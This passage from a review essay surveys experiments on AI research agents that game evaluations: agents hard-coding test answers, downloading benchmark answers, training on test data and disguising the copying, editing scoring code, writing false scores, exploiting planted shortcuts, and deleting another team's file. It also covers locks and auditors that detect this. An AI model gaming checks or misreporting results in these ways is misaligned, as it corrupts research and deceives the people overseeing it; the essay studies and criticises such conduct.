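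Either way the benefit is large, and most of it appears early. The gap is already 16.5 points after three hours, before a long search has had time to overfit its validation data. It is safer to say that performance without the protocol stalled than that it declined. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe it as peaking and then degrading, but the table shows a drop of only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, with standard errors above four, and the medal rate rose by a point over the same period.

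### Was it noise?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy, inconsistent scoring caused the problems that earlier work attributed to overfitting. Their best evidence is that, under their protocol, test results kept improving over 72 hours even when the final entry was chosen using the same 10% of the data that guided the search. If the search had been overfitting to that data, those results should have worsened over time. Choosing the final entry using the untouched selection data was only marginally better, so repeated use of one fixed validation set with hidden labels did little harm over that period.

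This is good evidence about the protocol but weaker evidence about what goes wrong without it. Removing the protocol changes several things at once: who writes the scoring code, whether all candidates face the same examples, whether the agent can see the labels, and whether the final choice uses separate data. The comparison of the two selection methods suggests that the last change matters little, but no comparison separates the effects of the other three.

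Changing splits probably explain only part of a loss of 15 percentile points. They can do harm because a mediocre solution can win by drawing an easy split. But in the hyperparameter searches that Schneider and colleagues studied, drawing a new split for every configuration did only slight harm on average and sometimes helped.

An agent's own scoring code may be faulty. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, an agent stored the correct outcomes as words but set its scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function returned a loss of zero, the best possible, whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on the agent's reported score would therefore never replace this entry with a better one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues count such bugs as evaluation noise, but unlike the error from a lucky data split, this one would not shrink with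 more data or average out over repeated runs. Using an external scorer removes it.

The dispute is also partly about what "overfitting" means. Choosing the solution with the luckiest validation split is a form of the selection bias described earlier, and many people would call that overfitting. The AIRA2 results are evidence only against the narrower idea that agents gradually learn the quirks of a fixed validation set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that this could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

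### Records that didn't survive an audit

Hidden labels protect a score only if the agent can't get the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent machine-learning research. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 tasks. They then read the code of every solution and found that only six of the 11 were free of problems.

The worst case was FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. The agent downloaded the original dataset, built a table matching each test question to its answer, and scored a perfect 1.0, when the published best was 0.78. On a pronoun-resolution task, it trained on a public file that happened to contain the test examples. On a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the benchmark in training. In the last two cases, both sentence-comparison tasks, the agent started from models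 that others had already trained for a nearly identical purpose. Many engineers would consider that sensible, but it is weak evidence of the agent's skill at research.

Four of the six clean results came from predicting molecular properties. On these tasks the agent trained its models from scratch and beat the published record by 8% to 29%.

### Compressing what an agent learned

Bertran and colleagues tested Claude Opus on eight tasks, including predicting income from census records, judging the sentiment of film reviews, classifying images and training a small language model. A separate program held the validation examples and returned only scores. The explorer agent made up to several hundred attempts per task, and its validation results stayed close to its results on hidden data throughout.

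At each new best score, or checkpoint, they ran the compression test described earlier, with summaries of at most 32 tokens. The third agent, which saw only the summary and the training data, reproduced the result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same count. In a separate test, a language-model recipe with about 30 unusual choices could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one.

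The test for success is lenient, however. A reproduction passes if its validation score is no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms. In the one-bit runs, the final classifier for film reviews scored 94.3%, so anything above about 89.5% would pass. Bertran and colleagues also ran the third agent with a blank summary, and it reached 91.1% on held-out reviews. On the census task it reached 79.2%, against a final score of 81.9%. Both results would pass without any information from the explorer. The standard is harder to meet on the gene-expression task, where the blank summary led to 61.8% and the one-bit search ended at 74.9%, so passing there does show that the summary contained useful information.

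On hidden data, explorers on the one-bit ladder matched or slightly outperformed explorers that saw full scores on all eight tasks, over three runs per task. For the five classification tasks, validation and hidden accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, within the limits set by the description-length bound. The improvements were apparently large enough that the explorers needed to know only the direction of each change in score. A loop looking for gains of a tenth of a point might need the full scores.

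### Making agents overfit on purpose

Bertran and colleagues then tried to produce overfitting. They gave the explorer the validation examples with their labels, told it that its "sole objective" was to maximise validation accuracy, and added that earlier agents had done very well. On several tasks they also made memorising more rewarding. They cut CIFAR-10's validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and gave 10% of the images wrong labels. They cut ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500.

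The agents used the validation data for training. Some mixed it into the training set, and others finished with a round of training on it alone. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data.

A third agent with a 128-token summary and no validation data failed to reproduce any of the 38. It also failed at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which were false alarms. The check needs no hidden test, so a team without spare data could use it.

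The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common overfitting is. Here 38 of 44 alarms were correct, but more than a third of the checkpoints had overfitted. If only one in twenty had, about two in three alarms would be false at the same error rates. The check would also miss an inflation of one or two points, which falls below both thresholds but could determine which of two methods looks better.

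The experiment changed access and instructions together, and sometimes the data too. No group of agents got the aggressive prompt without the validation examples, so the result can't show how much harm the wording would do by itself.

### Code that is fast only in the test

The most alarming rates come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study by the company Weco AI for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The study tested three models on two kinds of task, with 100 search steps and three runs for each combination.

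In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran in isolation, but the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained using it. In ten further tasks, the agent wrote programs for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw scores on a few test cases, and the researchers scored the result on the full hidden set.

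In this study, a run counts as metric gaming if its visible score improved and its hidden score didn't. 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of the other runs met this definition. With no countermeasure, the rate for kernel runs ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The definition includes many honest failures. If an operation takes up 5% of training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, overall training speeds up by only about 2.6%, which a noisy measurement could easily hide. A kernel that leaves out the calculations needed for training is a more serious fault. It will look fast in isolation and fail in use, whether the agent left them out knowingly or never thought about training. The study's counts don't separate these cases, so they measure how often a gain on the proxy failed to carry over and can't be read as rates of cheating.

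On the kernel tasks, the share of runs that succeeded on the visible measure exceeded the share that succeeded on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The study takes this widening gap as a sign that long searches drift towards exploiting the proxy. Part of the growth is automatic, because the best visible score can only rise and a run with no visible gain at step 10 can't yet count as gaming. But the gap would not have doubled if the extra steps had mostly brought real speed-ups.

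The researchers also had the model review its own search for signs of gaming and fed any warnings into later steps:

| When the model reviewed its search | Gaming on kernels (%) | Gaming on other problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

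Chance differences between the groups probably explain much of the pattern, because reviewing 15% of steps is unlikely to work well if reviewing 10% or 20% does nothing. Reviewing each new best score helped most on kernels but did the most harm elsewhere, so self-review is not yet a reliable remedy.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result with the same kernel design. Its agents rewrote the code around their own language model, and the system kept the versions that earned better grades on other kinds of task. On 38 combinations of kernel and training task not used in this selection, later agents gamed the metric less often than earlier ones. The grades did not measure gaming, and the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites reduced it.

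### Larger programs and missing requirements

The Weco AI team followed up with *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks. Agents get a written specification and visible tests for individual features, and hidden tests then combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping tables separately, while a hidden test does both in a single query.

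Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search steps did not reliably close the gap. In the most blatant case, an agent asked to write a compiler wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the test programs.

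A gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise even when an agent hasn't gamed the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and without access to their tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the extra failures on the hidden tests came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The test suite used during its development contained only valid programs.

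Hidden tests can also miss gaming. An agent that hard-codes the answers to the visible tests but also solves the problem properly will pass a hidden test. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the tests. Hidden tests added very little to what a language model could detect by judging the solutions.

### Quran recitation

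The two studies by Askarbekuly and colleagues show how much the way a loop is set up can matter when the task and the agents stay the same. In the first, each agent worked on all 258 recordings, with no hidden data, for at most 30 experiments or an hour. Whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report gave the correct verse numbers.

Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments in every run, and after 13 experiments Codex was only modestly ahead. Most of Codex's final lead came later, when it began writing special cases for the recordings it still got wrong. One of its programs contained a garbled transcript paired with its answer. Claude Code had the same reports but didn't hard-code any answers, so access to the reports allowed memorising but didn't always lead to it.

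In the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues split the recordings into 151 for the search and 107 for a hidden test. They also removed the answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the hidden test, and ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project with no trace of other runs. They made this last change after an early attempt in which Codex read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database. Claude Code had also twice saved notes for future runs. The researchers discarded the contaminated attempts from the second study and reran them.

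No program in the second study contained memorised verse numbers. On average, Codex's error was 0.231 higher on the hidden test than on the search data, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code. Nearly three quarters of Codex's increase comes from one recording in one run, so it is weak evidence of heavy overfitting. Only two of the hidden recordings were not recitation, and the program from that run failed to reject one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without that mistake, Codex's average increase would be about 0.065, close to Claude Code's.

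The same weakness affects the study's most striking practical claim, that the best agent-written program beat the existing hand-built one by a factor of ten, with an error of 0.079 against 0.760. The hand-built program had also failed to reject one of the two recordings. On the rest of the task, the hand-built program's error was about 0.26, a little over three times the agent-written program's 0.079. That is still a large improvement for an hour's unattended work, and the agent-written program is now in use.

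### Why the results differ

The experiments gave agents different things to exploit:

| Experiment | What the agent could see | Final measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 with its protocol | Scores from a fixed external program | New examples of the same task | Steady improvement for 72 hours |
| AIRA2 without it | Labels, and scores it computed itself | New examples of the same task | Much worse, and stalled after 24 hours |
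| Bertran and colleagues, main runs | External scores, or one bit | New examples of the same task | Little overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, forced overfitting | All validation examples and labels | New examples of the same task | 38 of 102 checkpoints overfitted |
| Quran recitation, first study | Correct answers to its mistakes | None | Codex memorised, Claude Code did not |
| Quran recitation, second study | Search data, but no answers in failure reports | New recordings | No memorised answers |
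| Kernel optimisation | Speed in isolation | Speed in real training | 73.8% of runs improved the first but not the second |

The clearest cases of memorising arose because agents had access to the answers. Codex copied verse numbers when the failure reports printed them, Bertran and colleagues' agents trained on validation examples when they had them, and AIRA2 looked up the answers to FinQA when it could download them. None of these experiments found memorising on that scale when an external program kept the labels and returned only scores. An agent can still adapt to scores alone, as the leaderboard attack shows, but the effect should be small with thousands of examples and a few hundred attempts that don't try to exploit the scores.

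Hiding the labels would not have helped in the kernel study, because the visible and hidden measures were different quantities. An agent could fail on the hidden measure without learning anything improper about the visible one. The remedy is a better proxy, such as a short training job run inside the loop. The kernel study tested whether a gain carries over to a harder use, while Bertran and colleagues tested whether it holds on more examples of the same kind, so their rates don't contradict each other.

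The amount of scoring noise also differed. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples in their main runs and scored every candidate with the same program. MLE-bench agents often have less data and write a new scoring procedure for each solution, so luck and bugs more often determine which solution scores best.

The effect of prompting is harder to judge. Bertran and colleagues urged their agents on, and the agents overfit. Askarbekuly and colleagues warned theirs that memorising would not carry over, and the memorising stopped. But in both cases the agents' access to answers changed at the same time. Askarbekuly and colleagues suspect that the warning mattered less than the other changes and suggest a study that varies only the warning.

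A longer search does more harm when agents can still find a shortcut to a better score. AIRA2 kept improving for three days on a score it could not easily fake. Codex, which could see the answers, ran out of general ideas after about a dozen experiments and then turned to individual recordings. The kernel agents had 100 steps to improve a score that only partly reflected training speed, and many of the later steps raised the score without making training faster.

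## Experiments on how agents choose metrics and treat the scoring code

In most experiments with hidden tests, the researchers chose the metric and the agent only tried to raise it. An agent that runs a whole project also picks the datasets, decides which metric to report, and selects the result that goes into the paper. If its choices make the results look better than they are, there are three possible explanations:

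- *Careless choice* doesn't depend on which option looks good. An agent that always takes the first dataset on a list is careless.
- *Biased choice* leans towards options that flatter the result, whether or not the agent's reasoning mentions this.
- *Deliberate gaming* means that the agent recognises that an action breaks a rule or defeats the purpose of the task, and takes it anyway.

An experiment can separate carelessness from bias by changing which option makes the agent's results look better and keeping everything else the same. To show that gaming was deliberate, researchers also need a clear rule and some record of the agent's reasoning.

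### Choosing datasets

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task so that the systems' language models could not have seen it in training. Each example is a sequence of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The rule combines several conditions that must all hold, for example that the sequence has exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol, and an even number of squares.

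For the first experiment, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. The harder ones had more complex rules, more kinds of symbol or longer sequences. Each dataset had a random five-letter name, and the order of the list changed from run to run. The systems had to choose four datasets. In one condition they also saw the best previous accuracy on each dataset, but these figures were invented and set higher for the easier datasets. Each system made 1,000 attempts per condition, though not every attempt named a dataset.

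Agent Laboratory mostly chose the datasets listed first. When previous results were shown, 82.4% of its 945 selections were the first four datasets on the list. Without those results, the figure was 79.6% of 927. This careless selection did no harm on a shuffled list, but on an ordinary one, whoever writes the list effectively chooses the datasets.

The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently:

| Difficulty of chosen datasets | With previous results (%) | Without previous results (%) | Difference (points) |
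|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1 | 18.0 | +29.1 |
| Moderate | 16.4 | 17.9 | −1.5 |
| Standard | 11.5 | 22.6 | −11.1 |
| Hard | 9.0 | 18.2 | −9.2 |
| Extreme | 15.9 | 23.3 | −7.4 |

Only the previous results differed between the conditions, so they must have caused the shift towards easy datasets, though it is less clear why. The task was to improve on the previous best, and a high previous score leaves little room for improvement, so a system looking for an impressive lead should have preferred the hard datasets. It may have taken high scores as a sign of a good benchmark. The system was also instructed to explain how its choice suited its algorithm's strengths, which gave it a reason to choose favourable datasets.

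Luo and colleagues add that the systems did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well. That is weak evidence of good conduct, because the systems chose the datasets before running any method. The experiment can detect carelessness and a bias towards easy data, but not an agent that tries all 20 datasets and reports the best four.

### Choosing metrics

The second experiment needed two metrics that were equally valid but could disagree. Luo and colleagues defined shape-weighted accuracy as

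(sum of shape counts over correctly classified sequences) ÷ (sum of shape counts over all sequences),

where a sequence's shape count is the number of different shapes in it, from one to four. Suppose a test has two sequences, one with four shapes and one with a single shape. A classifier that gets only the first right scores 4/5, or 80%, and one that gets only the second right scores 20%. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours.

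Luo and colleagues then made one metric look worse by putting wrong labels on 30% of the test sequences that contained all four shapes. This left a simple classifier's shape-weighted score 3.4 points below its colour-weighted score. In a second version, they mislabelled 30% of the sequences with all four colours instead, and the colour-weighted score was 5.0 points below the shape-weighted score. A system that prefers metrics that make its results look better should therefore report the colour-weighted score in the first version and the shape-weighted score in the second. They also varied which metric the instructions mentioned first, and ran each of the four combinations ten times per system.

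Agent Laboratory's choice of metric depended far more on which metric came first than on which made its results look better. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it made the results look worse. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs and only shape-weighted accuracy in the other three. All three were in the version where shape-weighted accuracy looked better. This is the only sign that the system favoured the better-looking metric, and the difference between three runs in ten and none in ten could easily be chance. The system's logs show that it chose its metric while planning, before it had any results.

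The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only the shape-weighted metric in 2 runs. In the other 16 it used neither and substituted something else, such as its training loss or a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system deliberately misused metrics. With only ten runs per combination, though, their experiment would probably miss a mild preference. It also can't show whether the substitutes made the results look better, because the researchers controlled only the two weighted scores.

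### Undocumented changes to the data

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems looked at them. A perfect classifier that has never seen those labels should score about 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score suggests a leak. They ran each system 20 times.

One Agent Laboratory run scored 71%, just above the 70% ceiling, and five runs of The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it, four of them with scores between 97% and 100%. The code showed that neither system had peeked. They had used only part of the supplied data or generated a new dataset, which need not contain any flipped labels. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training and prototyping as the reason.

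The final papers often left this out, so a reader would take a perfect score for a result on the official benchmark. A second Agent Laboratory run also replaced the data with a synthetic set, but it scored only 66%, so the score alone would not have revealed the substitution. The score reveals a leak only if it rises above the ceiling. Several runs scored around 50%, no better than guessing, and a leak that raised one of them to 60% would have gone unnoticed unless someone read the code.

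Judging from the logs, the cause appears to be carelessness, because the systems chose something quicker to run. Luo and colleagues suspect that internal feedback also contributed by rewarding whatever produced a high score quickly, which would make the behavior a bias as well.

### Choosing which result to report

The clearest bias appeared when the systems chose among finished experiments. Both systems produced several versions of a project, and a language model decided which was most promising after reading the plans, code and results, including test scores.

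Luo and colleagues collected five versions of each of 20 projects, chosen so that the ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, giving the version with the best training and validation results the worst test result, and so on down the list. The selector judged each set of five ten times, for 200 choices per condition:

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original (%) | Agent Laboratory, reversed (%) | AI Scientist v2, original (%) | AI Scientist v2, reversed (%) |
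|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate about half the time once that candidate had the highest test score. A selector that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions. This is strong evidence of bias but weak evidence of intent, because the systems' developers had given the selector the test scores. Hiding those scores, as AIRA2's protocol does, would remove the problem.

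The experiment also doesn't measure how much this inflates the scores in an ordinary paper. Reversed scores are an extreme case, because versions that do well on validation data usually do well on test data too. If five versions were all truly 80% accurate, picking the best of them on 10,000 test examples would raise the reported accuracy by only about half a percentage point. The inflation would be larger with a smaller test set or a longer search.

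### Auditing the paper, the logs and the code

To test whether a reviewer could catch these problems, Luo and colleagues built an automated auditor from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four problems, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The auditor first saw only the finished paper, then the paper with the logs and code.

| Problem | Accuracy from the paper alone (%) | Accuracy with logs and code (%) |
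|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Data leakage | 45.5 | 80.0 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0 | 73.5 |
| Selecting on test results | 53.5 | 70.0 |
| Overall | 51.4 | 74.0 |

The auditor did about as well as chance from the paper alone, which makes sense because a paper that reports one good run looks the same whether the system did one run or fifty. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. They gave the auditor both together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

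An auditor with 74% accuracy is still not accurate enough to work unsupervised. With logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If only one project in ten had a given flaw, more than three quarters of its flags would be false alarms. The systems had also produced too few examples of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted some by hand, and the auditor might do worse on leaks that occur naturally.

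### Locking the scoring code

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 chose badly among legitimate options. An agent with write access to the scoring code can also change the measurement. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested how far different restrictions prevent this. The agents worked on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying CIFAR-10 images, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. In each episode, an agent proposed edits to a fresh copy of the project. A separate program applied the edits, ran training and scoring, and logged which files the code opened. This program then compared the reported score with one from a trusted copy of the scoring code.

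The four access regimes cover every combination of two restrictions. Atinafu and Cohen first tried them against a scripted attacker, which always tried both to alter the scoring and to read the test data during training:

| Regime | Can training code read test data? | Code that sets the score | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Yes | The agent's editable copy | Both |
| Evaluator lock | Yes | The original, kept outside the workspace | Reading test data |
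| Training denial | No | The agent's editable copy | Altering the score |
| Full lock | No | The original, kept outside the workspace | Neither |

For each combination of regime and model, all 120 episodes gave the same result. These results follow almost directly from the design, but they confirm that the restrictions worked and that neither substitutes for the other.

Atinafu and Cohen tested what agents do when nobody tells them to cheat. They ran two ordinary agent types, "naive" and "instruction", with a prompt that only asked for a better metric. The agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the episodes. Where that code was editable, half of the episodes ended with a compromised score, and scoring with the outside copy of the code cut this to zero. The logs recorded no attempts to read test data during training, although they could miss reads by a separate program that the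 training script had started.

The figure of one half pools two agent types with equal numbers of episodes, and it is the same for both language models. It would also be one half if one type edited the scoring code in every episode and the other never did. The paper gives no breakdown by type, so it is unclear whether both types tampered some of the time or one type always did.

The language models were also small and old, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. An "attempt" meant any edit that touched the scoring script or changed how it reported the metric, so a clumsy rewrite by a weak model would count. Reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones, which random bugs alone would not explain well. But the experiment detected tampering by its effect and did not test whether the agent understood what it was doing. The results are therefore better evidence that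 the lock works than of how today's agents behave.

With ordinary agents, regimes that locked the evaluator raised the median running time by roughly 25% to 31%. In control episodes where the agent made no edits, full locking added only about 2%, and the detectors raised no false alarms.

### When the metric is broken

In *research loops and self-improvement*, Saponati (2026) tested agents in a loop modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch. The scoring function returned the same number whatever the model did, so no honest change could improve the score. The agents could not edit that function, but their own training script called it and saved the result, so they could change the number before it was recorded.

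The three OpenAI models responded differently to the fault. GPT-5.5 often noticed it, sometimes within five experiments, while GPT-5.3-Codex usually took at least 20. Both tried to repair the measurement but eventually wrote false, better scores into the record. The loop accepted any lower number as progress, so each false score led to a lower one. GPT-5.3-Codex lowered its scores in small steps, while GPT-5.5 jumped to zero, then to negative values, and finally to minus infinity. GPT-5.5 then noted that nothing could improve on its score and returned to ordinary experiments. The third model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, never noticed the fault or faked a score, but it completed only three runs because of crashes.

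This comes closer to deliberate gaming than anything in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, because the agents had identified the fault before they exploited it. However, the situation was artificial. The loop rewarded only lower numbers, and Saponati thinks its structure may have constrained the agents too much.

A follow-up experiment is closer to what can go wrong in normal use. Saponati replaced the constant with a random number that varied around a fixed value (standard deviation 0.02 bits per byte). No agent faked a score this time, but none realized that the metric was broken. GPT-5.5 noticed that the scores were noisy and began trying different random seeds, treating a lucky seed as an improvement.

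Noise of this size can be mistaken for progress. A loop that keeps the best of 50 such scores will on average accept three or four "improvements" after the first run and report a total gain of about 0.045 bits per byte, which is more than the 0.030 that Wijaya's unrestricted agent gained on English text. Running the unchanged script several times at the start would show how much the scores vary, and comparing a deliberately crippled model with the original would show that the score does not depend on the model at all.

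### Optional shortcuts in the data

Saponati's agents had no honest way to improve. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave agents tasks in which they could simply leave the shortcut alone. The agents worked with tables of synthetic data and a read-only scoring script, and tried to get the best score on a visible test set. The researchers planted a different weakness in each of three tasks:

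- In the first, records from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training and the visible test data. An agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it.
- In the second, each visible test record had near-copies in the training data with the same answer.
- In the third, the labels were coin flips. No honest method could beat 50%, and the right response was to say so.

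A hidden test set had none of these weaknesses. In the first two tasks, the data also contained a real pattern, so a model that did not exploit the weaknesses could still do fairly well on the hidden set.

Across seven agents and about 1,260 runs, two language-model judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the shared sources, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Among the agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 the lowest (20.8%). However, Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%.

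These figures mix all three kinds of choice. The judges were told to count as reward hacking both intentional exploits and ordinary optimisation that ended up fitting a misleading test. In the standard condition, agents were not told to ignore a record's source or warned that the final test would use new sources. A competent analyst might use the source in good faith, because it helps if the same users will appear again.

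In the second condition, the prompt warned agents about leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. This condition is more informative because an agent that still uses a shortcut has either failed to recognise it or ignored the warning. The overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate dropped from 62.2% to 37.8%, but four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

Prasad and colleagues had another model read the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking, to check whether the agents were aware of the shortcut. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of these runs, but it took different forms. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its runs and questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% and submitted the solution anyway. Questioning a shortcut and still using it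 is much better evidence of deliberate gaming than describing it as a success, because an agent can find a useful pattern without realising that it is illegitimate.

Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate, which was 56.3% with this step and 55.6% without it.

The same researchers ran the original autoresearch task with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they told the agents that funding depended on the results or set impossible targets. They suggest that the task's detailed instructions helped, and that an open-ended task always leaves an agent some honest change to try. These tests were small and preliminary, but they suggest that the high rates of cheating seen with planted shortcuts won't carry over to every loop.

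### Test data in post-training

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, found misuse of test data in a more realistic setting. They asked agents to do post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. For each of 28 combinations of small model and benchmark, an agent had ten hours, one graphics processor and open internet access to raise the model's score. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, changing the scoring script, and starting from any model but the one supplied.

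A language model then inspected the code from each run. In the extended evaluation, it raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Some agents loaded the test set and trained on it directly. Others copied test questions into data they called synthetic, or used public datasets that contained similar questions. Some studied which test items their model failed and wrote training examples to match.

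Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the flags in 84 runs, or about one run in seven if each flag belongs to a different run. Eight of the 12 were for HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which it had only 12 runs. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and rule-breaking, because Opus 4.6 also had the best overall score, 23.2%. The evidence is weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, and Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as agents such as Kimi K2.5, so it had more chances to be flagged.

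This study gives more evidence about intent than most because the rules were explicit and the agents left comments in their code. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on part of a benchmark that was labeled "train" but contained the test questions, which looks like a careless mistake. In one case, Opus 4.6 changed the names in copied problems but kept their content, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made model and said so in a comment.

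One run falls between carelessness and intent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early on that it must not use a commercial model to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule had dropped out of the text the agent could still see. An agent's earlier acknowledgment of a rule therefore doesn't prove that it broke the rule knowingly.

The inspector can overcount violations, because its instructions were to treat unclear cases of overlap as violations, and it can miss contamination that came through an obscure dataset. The rules also left a grey area, because agents could look at the test questions and score their models on them as often as they liked.

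The rules seem to have reduced cheating. When Prasad and colleagues removed four of the prohibitions from the same benchmark, Claude cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. The runs also differed in length and in the model being trained, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Current cheating rates

Most of the agents in these experiments are no longer the newest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives more recent figures for 20 models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*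 (2026) lists several of the rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8 |

The rates vary too widely for noise to explain, so there is no single "cheating rate" for AI agents. The low figures at the top do not show that newer models have solved the problems Prasad and colleagues found, because the tasks and definitions differ. Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example Faisal describes, an agent freed up storage by deleting a file another team was using, which is bad conduct but has little to do with research metrics.

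The measured rate of cheating also depends on how researchers detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions. The institute counts an agent as cheating when the agent goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

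A low rate of cheating per run can still matter in a research loop, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest. If each run had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, a search of 100 runs would have a 55% chance of including at least one case, and at 4.1% the chance would be over 98%. A successful cheat is also likely to score near the top of the search, so it is more likely than an honest run to become the final result.

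## Experiments in which agents build the evaluation

In most of the experiments above, people supplied the measures, even when agents could choose among them or tamper with them. An agent can also write the whole test, including the questions, the code that grades the answers, and the weight of each question in the final score. The main argument for letting it do so is that it could save time, money, and labor. A loop that improves AI systems has to score every new version, and a benchmark made of long, realistic tasks is slow and expensive to run. *EvalBuilder* (2026) points out that designing a good benchmark also takes a lot of human effort and expert knowledge. When a loop enters a new field, there may be no benchmark yet.

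The benchmarks that *AutoSciBench* (2026) generated for scientific agents were harder than the hand-made originals and received higher average quality scores in all three domains. But a hard, well-written test can still rank systems wrongly. The most direct way to check for this is to run it on models whose abilities other benchmarks have already measured.

### EvalResearchBench

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, asked nine agents to build a cheap test that reproduces the results of expensive ones. The targets were 14 established benchmarks: six in coding, three in reasoning, and five in "co-work", which means office tasks such as gathering information and writing professional documents. Each agent went through the same procedure:

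1. It received descriptions of the targets, sample tasks, records of past runs, and access to four candidate models, with their scores on six of the targets.
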